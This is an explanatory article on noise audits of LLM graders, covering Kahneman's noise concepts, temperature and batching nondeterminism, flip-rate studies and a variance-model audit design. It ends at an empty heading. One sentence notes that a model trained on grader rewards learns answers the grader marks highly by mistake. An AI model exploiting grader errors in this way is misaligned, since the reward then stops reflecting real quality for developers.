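# Noise audits of LLM graders: whether rubrics and repeated sampling make AI evaluations more consistent

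## What noise audits and decision hygiene are, and what an LLM grader does

A noise audit is a study in which several people judge the same cases independently, to measure how much their judgements vary. Decision hygiene is a set of procedures for reducing that variation. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised both ideas in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, which covers judgements by underwriters, judges, doctors and recruiters.

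The same ideas now matter in AI testing, much of which relies on LLM graders. An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers, usually ones that other models wrote. If running the grader again or using a different one would give a different mark, the mark depends partly on luck.

A procedure can make a grader agree with itself, make different graders agree with each other, or make the grades correct. These effects are easy to confuse, but a procedure can achieve one without the others, and much of the research on human professionals addresses only one or two of them.

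### The insurance audit

In 2015 Kahneman and his collaborators gave 48 underwriters at a large insurance company realistic summaries of risks and asked them to set premiums as they did in their jobs. The company's executives expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as Kahneman and Sibony reported in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021).

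The 55% has a precise meaning. Take two underwriters at random, find the difference between their premiums for the same risk, and divide it by the average of the two:

noise index = |premium A − premium B| ÷ ((premium A + premium B) ÷ 2)

If one underwriter asks $9,500 and the other $16,700, the index is the $7,200 difference divided by the $13,100 average, or 55%. Dividing by the lower premium instead would give 76%, and dividing by the higher one would give 43%.

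Secondary accounts often misreport the 55% figure. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*, a trade article, describes it as the variance between "the high and low prices" that the underwriters provided. The article then seems to present the $9,500 and $16,700 pair as more extreme than the typical case, when that pair is the typical case. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 48 premiums would be much larger than 55%.

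Kahneman's own figures also vary a little. In a 2018 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), he defined the index the same way but gave 50% for underwriters and about 58% for the staff who assess claims. The book's medians are 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, according to the strategy+business review *How noisy is your company?* (2021). An earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, *Noise* (2016), gives averages of 48% and 60% for two unnamed financial firms. The exact 55% is therefore unreliable, but every one of these figures is at least four times the 10% that executives guessed. That was also the median guess among 828 senior executives across industries surveyed for the book.

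### Why noise can be measured without the right answer

Nothing in the index refers to the correct premium. The reason lies in what Kahneman, talking to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called a "completely trivial" equation that is nonetheless extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error is a judgement minus the right answer. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. Each error is therefore the bias plus that judgement's distance from the average judgement. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because distances from an average add up to zero, so the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared.

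Suppose the right premium in the example above was $12,000. The two errors are −$2,500 and +$4,700, the bias is +$1,100, and each premium is $3,600 from their average. In squared dollars, the mean squared error is 14.17 million, of which bias contributes 1.21 million and noise 12.96 million. If the right premium was $20,000 instead, the mean squared error rises to 60.57 million, and all of the increase comes from bias. Noise still contributes 12.96 million, because it depends only on how far the premiums are from their average.

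In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare measuring noise to looking at the back of a shooting target. Someone who sees only the bullet holes, with no bull's-eye, can tell a tight cluster from a scatter, but not whether the tight cluster landed anywhere near the centre.

An audit that measures only noise can't show whether judgments are correct. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a bathroom scale that always reads exactly four pounds too low, which has no noise but is wrong every time. According to the equation, reducing noise reduces error if bias stays the same, but a procedure that reduces noise can also change bias. If every underwriter follows the same mistaken rule, their premiums will converge while the average moves further from the correct value.

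### Level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise

Judgements of the same case can vary for different reasons. Level noise is variation in judges' average severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another overall. Stable pattern noise is lasting disagreement between judges about which cases deserve harsher or more lenient sentences. Occasion noise is the variation when the same judge decides the same case again, perhaps in a different mood or at a different time of day.

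A toy example shows the difference between level noise and pattern noise. Judge A gives a robber ten years and a fraudster two, while Judge B gives each of them six. Both judges average six years, so there is no level noise, and their four-year disagreement over each defendant is all pattern noise. If Judge A had instead given the robber ten years and the fraudster six, and Judge B had given them six and two, the disagreement would have been all level noise.

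The components add up as squares. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, state the rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where system noise is the total spread among judges and occasion noise is a subset of pattern noise. Splitting pattern noise into its two parts gives:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

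The classic data come from American courts. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 fictional cases; the analysis covers 208 of the judges. Each case was a card with seven facts, such as the offence (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the amount of money involved. The average prison term was seven years. According to Kahneman and Sibony, two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on the same case.

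Because every judge sentenced every case, Clancy and colleagues could divide the variance of the sentences (the square of the standard deviation) by source:

| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| The judge's overall severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions, mostly between judge and case | 34% | 44% | 58% |

For prison time, the 21% is level noise. The 34% is mostly pattern noise, though Clancy and colleagues also include some interactions between features of the cases themselves. They traced 22.8 points to judges weighing particular features differently. About half of that, 11.7 points, came from the type of offence. Some judges took fraud much more seriously, relative to bank robbery, than others did. If the total variance is set at 100, level noise is √21, or 4.6, and pattern noise is at most √34, or 5.8. Their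 variances add, so together they come to at most √55, or 7.4, rather than the 10.4 you would get by adding 4.6 and 5.8. Removing the smaller component therefore reduces total noise by less than you might expect.

In the columns for supervised time and fines, the identity of the judge explains much of the variation and the facts of the case explain almost none. The same people looking at the same cards were far noisier in some units than in others, which suggests that the scale of a judgement matters as well as the judge.

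The study has two limits that matter for any audit. First, each judge saw each case only once, so occasion noise is included in the interactions and can't be separated from stable pattern noise. Second, the cards gave judges little information about each case. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that more information might reduce some of the disagreement, while Kahneman and Sibony argue that real courtrooms must be noisier because real cases are more complex. The data don't show which view is right.

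### How an audit is run

Kahneman and colleagues describe the protocol they used in the two financial firms, with about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other. In outline:

1. Managers of the unit write several realistic case files that cover the usual range of problems.
2. Executives say in advance how much disagreement they expect. In these firms they said 5% to 10%.
3. Everyone in the unit works on the cases on the same day, separately, and puts a dollar amount on each. In these firms people spent about half a day on two to four cases.
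4. The organisers don't tell participants that the study is about reliability, so that nobody compares notes.
5. The researchers compute the noise index for every pair of participants on every case, then average it by case and overall.

For individual cases, the index ranged from 34% to 62% at one firm (six cases) and from 46% to 70% at the other (four cases). Seniority made no visible difference, as the index among people with five or more years in the job was 46% at the first firm and 62% at the second.

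An audit of this form measures total system noise without separating its components. To measure occasion noise separately, the same person has to judge the same case twice without recognising it, which is hard to arrange with people. In studies that came close to this, software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days gave two estimates that differed by 71% on average, and pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at only .61, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

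### Procedures that reduce noise

Kahneman and his co-authors chose the word "hygiene" because the procedures work like handwashing, which kills germs without anyone needing to know which ones. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony contrasts this with the usual approach of naming a bias and fighting it, which assumes that the errors mostly go in one direction. Three of the book's procedures matter most for grading.

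People form an overall impression quickly, and it then colours their view of every detail. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The decision hygiene remedy is to break the judgement into parts, assess each part on its own evidence, and leave the overall verdict until the end. Kahneman's phrase for this is "delay intuition", and he still allows intuition a role in the final verdict.

Kahneman and collaborators turned these ideas into a full procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, which they published in 2019 and which Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* summarises. The decision-maker first lists a handful of key attributes, which for a start-up investment might be the strength of the founders and the size of the market. They then score each attribute independently, based on how strongly the facts about it favour or oppose the decision. A deal-breaking fact ends the process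 early. Otherwise, they make an overall judgement once they have all the scores, which they do not have to combine by formula. The approach goes back to an interview procedure that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956. The evidence for the full protocol is limited, and consists largely of the record of structured interviews and the experience of one venture capital firm.

**Defined scales.** Two managers can agree entirely about an employee and still give ratings of 3 and 4, because "outstanding" means different things to them. This difference in how they use the scale is a source of level noise. Sibony advises replacing absolute ratings with relative ones where possible, since raters who know two people will mostly agree on which one has the better relationship skills. The 2019 article recommends percentiles ("in the top 10% of founders we have seen"). Percentiles also let a manager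 spot a miscalibrated rater, such as one who places 40% of cases in the top 10%, without knowing anything about the cases.

Averaging judgements made independently reduces noise because errors in different directions cancel out. With *n* independent judgements of equal quality, noise falls by a factor of √*n*. Conversable Economist quotes Kahneman as saying that four independent assessors cut the standard deviation of error "at least by a factor of two", and that twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise. Both claims slightly overstate the reduction. Four assessors halve the noise if their errors are fully independent, and reduce it by less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Twelve independent assessors still leave 29% of it. Kahneman also says, correctly, that averaging doesn't reduce shared bias, however many people take part.

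Organisations go wrong by not keeping judgements independent. Sibony describes a meeting in which three people are to forecast inflation and the boss speaks first. The other two drift towards the boss's number, which hides their disagreement without making anyone more accurate. Wahid and colleagues see the same risk in tumour boards, where cancer specialists discuss a case together, and suggest that members write down their recommendations beforehand. It also matters whose judgements are averaged, because asking one person twice can reduce only that person's occasion noise.

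### How good the evidence for structure is

The strongest human evidence comes from hiring. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and rates them on set criteria, whereas an unstructured interview is an open conversation after which the interviewer forms an impression. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of selection research put the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated these correlations at .42 and .19.

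Sackett and colleagues disagreed with the earlier work on statistical grounds. Employers observe the performance only of people they hired, so researchers adjust the raw correlations upwards to account for rejected applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustments were too large, though other specialists have defended larger ones. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones on either set of estimates, and the gap is wider in the newer set. But even structured interviews leave most of the variation in performance unpredicted, because a correlation of .42 accounts for only about 18% of it.

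These correlations are valuable evidence because they bear on correctness, the hardest of the three questions, but they don't show which part of a structured interview improves prediction. A structured interview combines better questions, separate scores, defined scales and often several interviewers. It could predict better because it collects more relevant information, apart from any reduction in noise. The hiring literature is therefore weak support for the narrower claim that splitting one verdict into several makes the overall verdict more consistent.

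Sentencing guidelines made American federal judges more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 led to mandatory guidelines, and the variation among judges' sentences dropped significantly. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. Many judges thought the more uniform sentences were not more just.

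The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, sees a tension between its advice to choose open-minded people as judges and its advice to bind them with tight rules, which such people may find stifling. Kling also faults the book for ignoring the long literature on quality control in manufacturing, where engineers worked on unwanted variation for most of the twentieth century. Kahneman himself told McKinsey that the book was "in a way, premature", because it came from about seven years' thought on a topic that deserved fifteen.

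### When some noise is acceptable

Kahneman and his coauthors define noise as *unwanted* variability, because some variability is useful. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that a team of people with different expertise should reflect different sides of a problem. Variation is also useful when a later step selects the best of many attempts, as in evolution.

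Even where variation is unwanted, removing all of it is not always worthwhile. The last part of the book discusses the optimal level of noise, which it puts above zero. Procedures to reduce noise take time and money. Rigid rules discard information that an individual judge may have about an unusual case, and professionals who feel treated like automatons resist or sabotage the system. Sibony's rule of thumb is to make the effort when the stakes justify it, such as when pricing an offer for a company.

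### What an LLM grader does

An LLM grader gets its whole task as a text prompt. The prompt usually contains an instruction to act as an evaluator, the question given to the tested model, and the answer or answers to be judged. Developers often add a reference answer and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, either a scale with descriptions or a list of separate checks. The prompt ends with the required format for the verdict.

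The verdict can be a score (say, from 1 to 10), a pass or fail for the whole answer or for each rubric item, or a preference between two answers. A single overall score with no verdict on each criterion is called a holistic score. Many developers also have the grader write out its reasoning before the verdict, and a short program then extracts the grade from the text.

Developers use such grades when an answer has no single correct wording that a program could check. On benchmarks, they use them to score essays, summaries, medical advice and customer-service replies, and then rank competing models by the results. They also use them to test whether a new version of a product is better than the last one, and whether a model complied with a dangerous request or refused it. Grades also serve as the reward in training, so a model learns to produce whatever its grader marks highly, including answers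 the grader marks highly by mistake.

The terms used in research on human judgment apply to LLM graders with little change. The case is the answer being graded, the judge is a particular model with a particular prompt, and the occasion is a single run. If one grader scores everything half a point lower than another, the difference is level noise. If two graders consistently disagree about whether a terse correct answer deserves more than a thorough flawed one, the difference is stable pattern noise. If a grader passes an answer on one run and fails the identical answer on another, the difference is occasion noise, which people who run AI evaluations call run-to-run variance.

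A language model ordinarily picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different grades, and an LLM grader needs auditing much as a human underwriter does. Kahneman and colleagues recommended replacing human judgement with algorithms because a formula always returns the same output for the same input, and in McKinsey Quarterly Sibony listed artificial intelligence among the things that would eliminate noise. That reasoning holds for a formula that weighs six facts about a loan applicant, but it doesn't extend to LLM graders. An LLM is easier to audit than a person, though, because a fresh call carries no memory of the last one, so it can grade the same case a hundred times.

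## Why the same grader gives different verdicts on the same answer

When an LLM grader gives the same answer two different grades, it is usually because the model chooses its words partly at random or because the hardware running it rounds sums differently from one call to the next. Developers can switch off the random choice on many models, but they have little control over the rounding. Both matter most when an answer is close to the line between two grades.

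### One grading call, step by step

The grader reads the prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A token is a word or part of a word. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the verdict is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest logits:

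probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*)

Here *z* is a token's logit and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the grader is about to write its verdict, only "pass" and "fail" are realistic options, and the logit for "pass" is higher by 0.4. The grader passes the answer 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. The formula is undefined at temperature zero, so the software takes the top token and the answer always passes. If the logit for "pass" were higher by 4 instead, the grader would pass the answer 98% of the time even at temperature 1. How much the verdict varies at a given temperature therefore depends on the gap between the two logits, which differs from answer to answer.

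Many graders write out their reasoning before the verdict, which gives random differences more opportunities to affect the result. The model computes each token from the text before it, so an early difference can change what follows. If one run starts by noting a missing step and another starts by praising the clear layout, the rest of their reasoning can also differ, making the same verdict much more likely in one run than in the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even rounding differences in a reasoning model's first few tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy.

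Repeated grades vary more at higher temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. But the average of the five scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with their intended level of sycophancy. This was a fairly easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging had already removed some of the noise.

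*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also found that temperature made little difference to correctness. It compared graders' marks for AI agents' use of software tools with those of a rule-based scorer. Changing the grader's temperature moved average agreement by at most 0.25 percentage points in the two pairings of grader and tested model it tried. It did not measure repeatability, but together the two studies suggest that a lower temperature can make a grader more consistent without making it more accurate.

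### Why temperature zero leaves some variation

Developers who want repeatable grades usually fix the model version and set the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling and should make the output identical each time. On commercial services, the same prompt still often produces different text.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and the total of 1,238 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

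A language model does sums like these constantly, but that alone doesn't explain why the order would change between calls. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. A full pass through a language model is just as repeatable, provided the server is processing exactly the same set of requests. The lab argues against a common explanation, that the order changes because the GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order.

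A shared server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. When the batch is large, each core can compute a complete sum on its own. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times and, if two tokens are nearly tied, a different token.

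Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch, so batching may also affect verdicts in this way. Providers also spread traffic across different generations of hardware, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that both the number and the version of the GPUs affect a model's output. Customers don't see how their requests are batched, routed or assigned to hardware. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measures how often verdicts change at temperature zero but treats rounding, expert routing and hardware differences only as hypotheses about the cause.

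Some of these changed verdicts may be harmless. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had graders choose the safer of two answers and found that some did not vote consistently at temperature zero. They note that small numerical noise can change a vote only if the logits for the two choices are almost equal, so a changed vote may mean that the answers are about equally safe. This is convincing for a grader that gives its verdict immediately, but less so for one that reasons first, because a near-tie between two unimportant words early on could lead to a different argument and a different verdict, even if the grader clearly favors one verdict by the end of each run.

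### What serving software can fix

Thinking Machines Lab's proposed solution is batch-invariant inference, in which the software adds up each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. This means rewriting the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different parts of the text) and a normalisation step called RMSNorm. The model runs slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up the work. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one test took 42 seconds instead of 26, but every repeat produced the same text.

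Developers of serving software, the programs that run models and answer requests, adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang server that builds on this work. The vLLM server also has one, which operators can turn on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation once limited the mode to NVIDIA's H100 generation of chips and newer ones, but vLLM now also lists older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel hardware. These modes help people who run the grader themselves, but people who use a commercial grader over the internet can't switch them on.

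Even on one's own server, vLLM's batch-invariant mode may not be enough to make a grader's verdicts repeatable. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had graders rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent the same 100 requests repeatedly without changing a byte. On four commercial providers, the full ranking typically matched between two rounds on the same day 74% to 88% of the time. On the researchers' own server, with batch-invariant mode on, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched when there was no other traffic, but 89% matched when eight other streams of requests were running.

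If the mode had worked as intended, the extra traffic would have made no difference. Zhu and Zhang tested only one model on one set-up, so batch-invariant inference may work elsewhere. Still, their result shows that operators should test a supposedly deterministic grader under realistic load before relying on it.

These percentages also depend on how much of the output has to match. In Zhu and Zhang's first replay, run at least 24 hours after the original requests, 22 of 100 rankings changed, and in half of those 22 the only change was a swap of two neighbouring solutions. The top-ranked solution stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Consistency was therefore 78%, 95% or 98.6%, depending on the measure, so a flip rate for pass-or-fail verdicts is not comparable with one for long rankings.

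### How often verdicts flip

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. Each model compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1.0, across 29 tasks in ten categories. The flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6% overall, with 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

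Few tasks had a flip rate near that average. The medians were 4% and 6%, and the verdict never changed on eight tasks for GPT-4o-mini and ten for GPT-4.1-mini. But each grader had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs. The rate could exceed 50% because the graders had a third option, declaring a tie. Most of the unstable tasks involved coding, writing or reasoning, but each category had so few tasks that this pattern could be a coincidence.

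There are two reasons not to read 13.6% as a general rate of random error. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the graders scored them separately, whereas ordinary evaluations include many easier comparisons. The experiment also randomised which answer appeared first in each run, and LLM graders often favour a particular position. A grader that always picked the first answer would therefore seem to change its verdict about half the time, even though its behaviour was predictable.

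The same problem affects a follow-up at temperature zero with ten runs per pair, in which the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching at the provider. But if the order of the answers still varied between runs, sensitivity to order could explain some or all of them.

Ayyagari avoids this by keeping the order fixed. Ten models each answered the prompts from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). The answers were then left unchanged while four graders compared each one with a fixed reference answer ten times at temperature zero. All four graders ran on Google's cloud platform, which reported the same version of each grader throughout.

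Ayyagari defines the flip rate differently, as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs split 8–2, the flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition but 36% by Ayyagari's, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, only items that ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% |
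| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main grader, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which corresponds to a split between 8–2 and 7–3. This disagreement rate, shown in the last column, is similar for every grader. The graders differ in how many items received mixed verdicts, which for Haiku was only about 19 out of 5,000. Most of Gemini's item-level noise averaged out in its overall ranking of the ten models.

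Haiku's near-perfect consistency may be due as much to the set-up as to the model. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Ayyagari measured a flip rate of 2.9% for Haiku, more than twenty times the rate in the main experiment. The pilot compared different answers and took the verdict from free text instead of a fixed format, and either difference could have affected the rate. Ayyagari also did not disable caching, in which a provider stores a reply and returns it when it gets the same request again. Caching would make any grader look more consistent than it is, and if it happened more often for Haiku than for the other graders, it would exaggerate Haiku's advantage.

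A grader's consistency also depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Gemini on Arena-Hard but less steady on the first questions of MT-Bench, where graders score each answer from 1 to 10. On those questions, the order of two models' scores changed between runs 14.7% of the time when Sonnet graded them, against 5.4% for Gemini. Gemini gave an average score of 9.58 there, so many of its comparisons may have been stable simply because both answers got top marks.

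The most recent dated model in these studies is a May 2026 version of Qwen, which Zhu and Zhang tested. The studies' flip rates may not hold for models released since then.

### When the temperature is missing

Some evaluations run at a high temperature because nobody set the temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the grader without specifying a temperature or a seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. For items near the pass mark, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs.

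Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more consistent but did not stop them from changing. Verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items that Tamba tested still changed, even with a setting that allowed only the most likely token at each step. Because these items were borderline, the result is weak evidence of how often a typical safety verdict would change. But a pass on such an item could clear a model for release when a second run would have blocked it.

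It is easy to leave a grader's temperature unset. This happened even in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how temperature affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Its main grader ran at temperature zero, but the researchers set no temperature for the second grader, which they used to validate the results, so it ran at the default of 1.0.

Some newer models no longer let developers set the temperature to zero. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not support a temperature setting, and Zhu and Zhang found a provider that rejected zero and accepted only 0.6. Anyone who uses such a model as a grader has to accept random sampling and measure its effect by repeating calls.

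### Version changes and missing verdicts

A grade can also change because the grader has changed. Providers sometimes redirect a general model name to a newer version, which may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Averaging repeated runs of the new version won't recover the old one's grades. Requesting a specific dated version prevents most such changes, though a provider can still alter the software and hardware that run it.

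An auditor can distinguish run-to-run variance from changes to the model by comparing repeats on the same day with repeats on different days. Zhu and Zhang tested one grader this way and found that rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% across two days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. If the model had changed overnight, agreement between days should have dropped more, so run-to-run variance is the better explanation here.

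Some providers attach an identifying code, called a system fingerprint, to each reply, but it was a poor substitute for this test. OpenAI returned 19 fingerprints in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint matched no more often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 88% of its rankings matched.

Parsing failures can also look like noise. The program that reads the grader's reply may find no verdict because the reply is too long or in the wrong format. If the program counts a missing verdict as a fail or a tie, the grade changes even though the grader never reached a different conclusion. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict. Many had hit the length limit before reaching the verdict at the end, apparently because the model was stuck repeating itself. Requiring a fixed format with a separate field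 for the verdict almost eliminated the failures.

How a study counts malformed replies can change its result considerably. Zhu and Zhang measured 98.7% agreement on their quiet server, leaving out malformed rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figure to 92.8%. Formatting errors also aren't always random. One of Zhu and Zhang's requests to DeepSeek produced the same malformed reply in all ten rounds, so more repeats would never have produced a usable ranking.

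## How to run a noise audit on an LLM grader

Repeating one grader's calls measures only its occasion noise. To measure level noise and stable pattern noise as well, an auditor needs a crossed design, in which several graders each score every answer, preferably several times. A simple statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

### The steps

In outline, the auditor should:

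1. Decide in advance how much disagreement would be acceptable.
2. Collect real answers, including borderline ones, and keep their text fixed.
3. Choose the graders, each a particular model with a particular prompt.
4. Have every grader score every answer at least twice, in independent calls.
5. Log each full reply with the model version, the time, the exact prompt and the response identifier, a code that the provider attaches to each new reply.
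6. Estimate the variance due to each source.
7. Compare the grades with a reference standard, if accuracy is also at issue.

The first step, taken from audits of people, is to decide how much disagreement is acceptable before seeing the results. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarises the procedure in the appendix to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, advises auditors to ask an organisation's leaders how much disagreement they would accept, and to get their commitment to the results in advance. The same precaution makes sense with LLM graders, since it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever noise turned up is tolerable.

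Borderline answers matter because graders agree on the easy ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders classify 141 replies to hazardous prompts as safe or unsafe. The graders were unanimous on most of them, and the 6% that were borderline drove the results. A random sample of 50 replies like these would contain about three borderline cases, too few to learn much from. An auditor can include more, but the audit will then overstate how noisy the grader is in ordinary use. It therefore helps to report the borderline cases separately.

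The answers have to stay the same across runs because the model that writes them is also noisy. If it wrote new answers for each run, their variation would be counted as part of the grader's occasion noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance caused by a model answering the same question differently each time from the variance caused by differences in question difficulty. When graders compare two answers, the auditor should keep the order fixed for the same reason, or run both orders and treat order as a separate source of variance.

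The graders that belong in the audit are the ones the auditor would actually use. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise audits suit employees who perform "an interchangeable function", and LLM graders are interchangeable in this sense if the auditor would accept a grade from any of them. Adding a grader that nobody would use inflates the measured noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested nine graders on items from the benchmark MT-Bench, including one deliberately weak grader and one outdated one. With all nine in the analysis, a single grader's reliability could reach at most 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many questions it graded. With only the six current models, the maximum was 0.80.

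To measure how much the prompt's wording affects grades, an auditor can give every model several versions of the prompt. In the statistics tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends settling the rubric first and then varying only features that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the order of the descriptions or the output format. Adding a criterion changes the judgement the model has to make, so disagreement with the original prompt's grades is not noise.

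Cost is rarely an obstacle. Messing graded each of the 141 replies eight times with every combination of three graders, five prompts and three temperatures, and the 50,760 calls cost about $12. A basic audit of 100 answers with five graders and two runs takes 1,000 calls, although each call costs more if the answers are long or the graders reason at length.

### The variance model

The model treats each score as a sum:

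score = mean + item + grader + item-by-grader + residual

The item is the answer being graded. Apart from the mean, each term is a distance above or below what the earlier terms predict.

| Term | What it measures | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all scores in the audit | None |
| Item | How much better or worse than average the graders as a group rate this answer | None |
| Grader | How much more lenient or severe than average this grader is | Level noise |
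| Item-by-grader | How much this grader favours or penalises this particular answer, beyond its usual severity | Stable pattern noise |
| Residual | How far this run is from the grader's own average for this answer | Occasion noise |

Suppose the mean score is 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the graders as a group rate one answer 1.0 point above that. One grader scores 0.6 points lower than average overall, and takes off a further 0.7 here because the answer is terse. If chance adds 0.5 on the first run, the score is 6.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 6.2, and if it subtracts 0.5 on the second, the score is 5.2.

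A whole audit contains thousands of such distances, and the model summarises each kind by its variance. Take these values, in squared points:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Stable pattern noise | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Occasion noise | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| System noise | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Suppose five graders each score 100 answers twice, which gives 500 pairs of scores. The two scores in a pair come from the same grader and the same answer, so they differ only by chance. The average variance within pairs is therefore a direct estimate of occasion noise, which is 0.25 in this example.

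Averaging each pair of scores, then removing each grader's overall severity and each answer's overall quality, leaves a variance of about 0.615. Averaging two runs halves the occasion noise variance of 0.25, so 0.125 of it remains in that figure. Subtracting it gives a stable pattern noise of 0.49.

The variance of the five graders' overall averages is about 0.366. This figure includes a little stable pattern noise and occasion noise, because each average covers only 100 answers. Subtracting their contribution, 0.615 ÷ 100, leaves 0.36 for level noise.

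A mixed-effects model in a statistical package does all this in one step and can also handle missing scores. When Kishore deleted 3% of the scores at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. But real graders don't fail at random, and if a grader fails mostly on long answers, the audit will underrepresent long answers for that grader.

### What the user of a single grader can see

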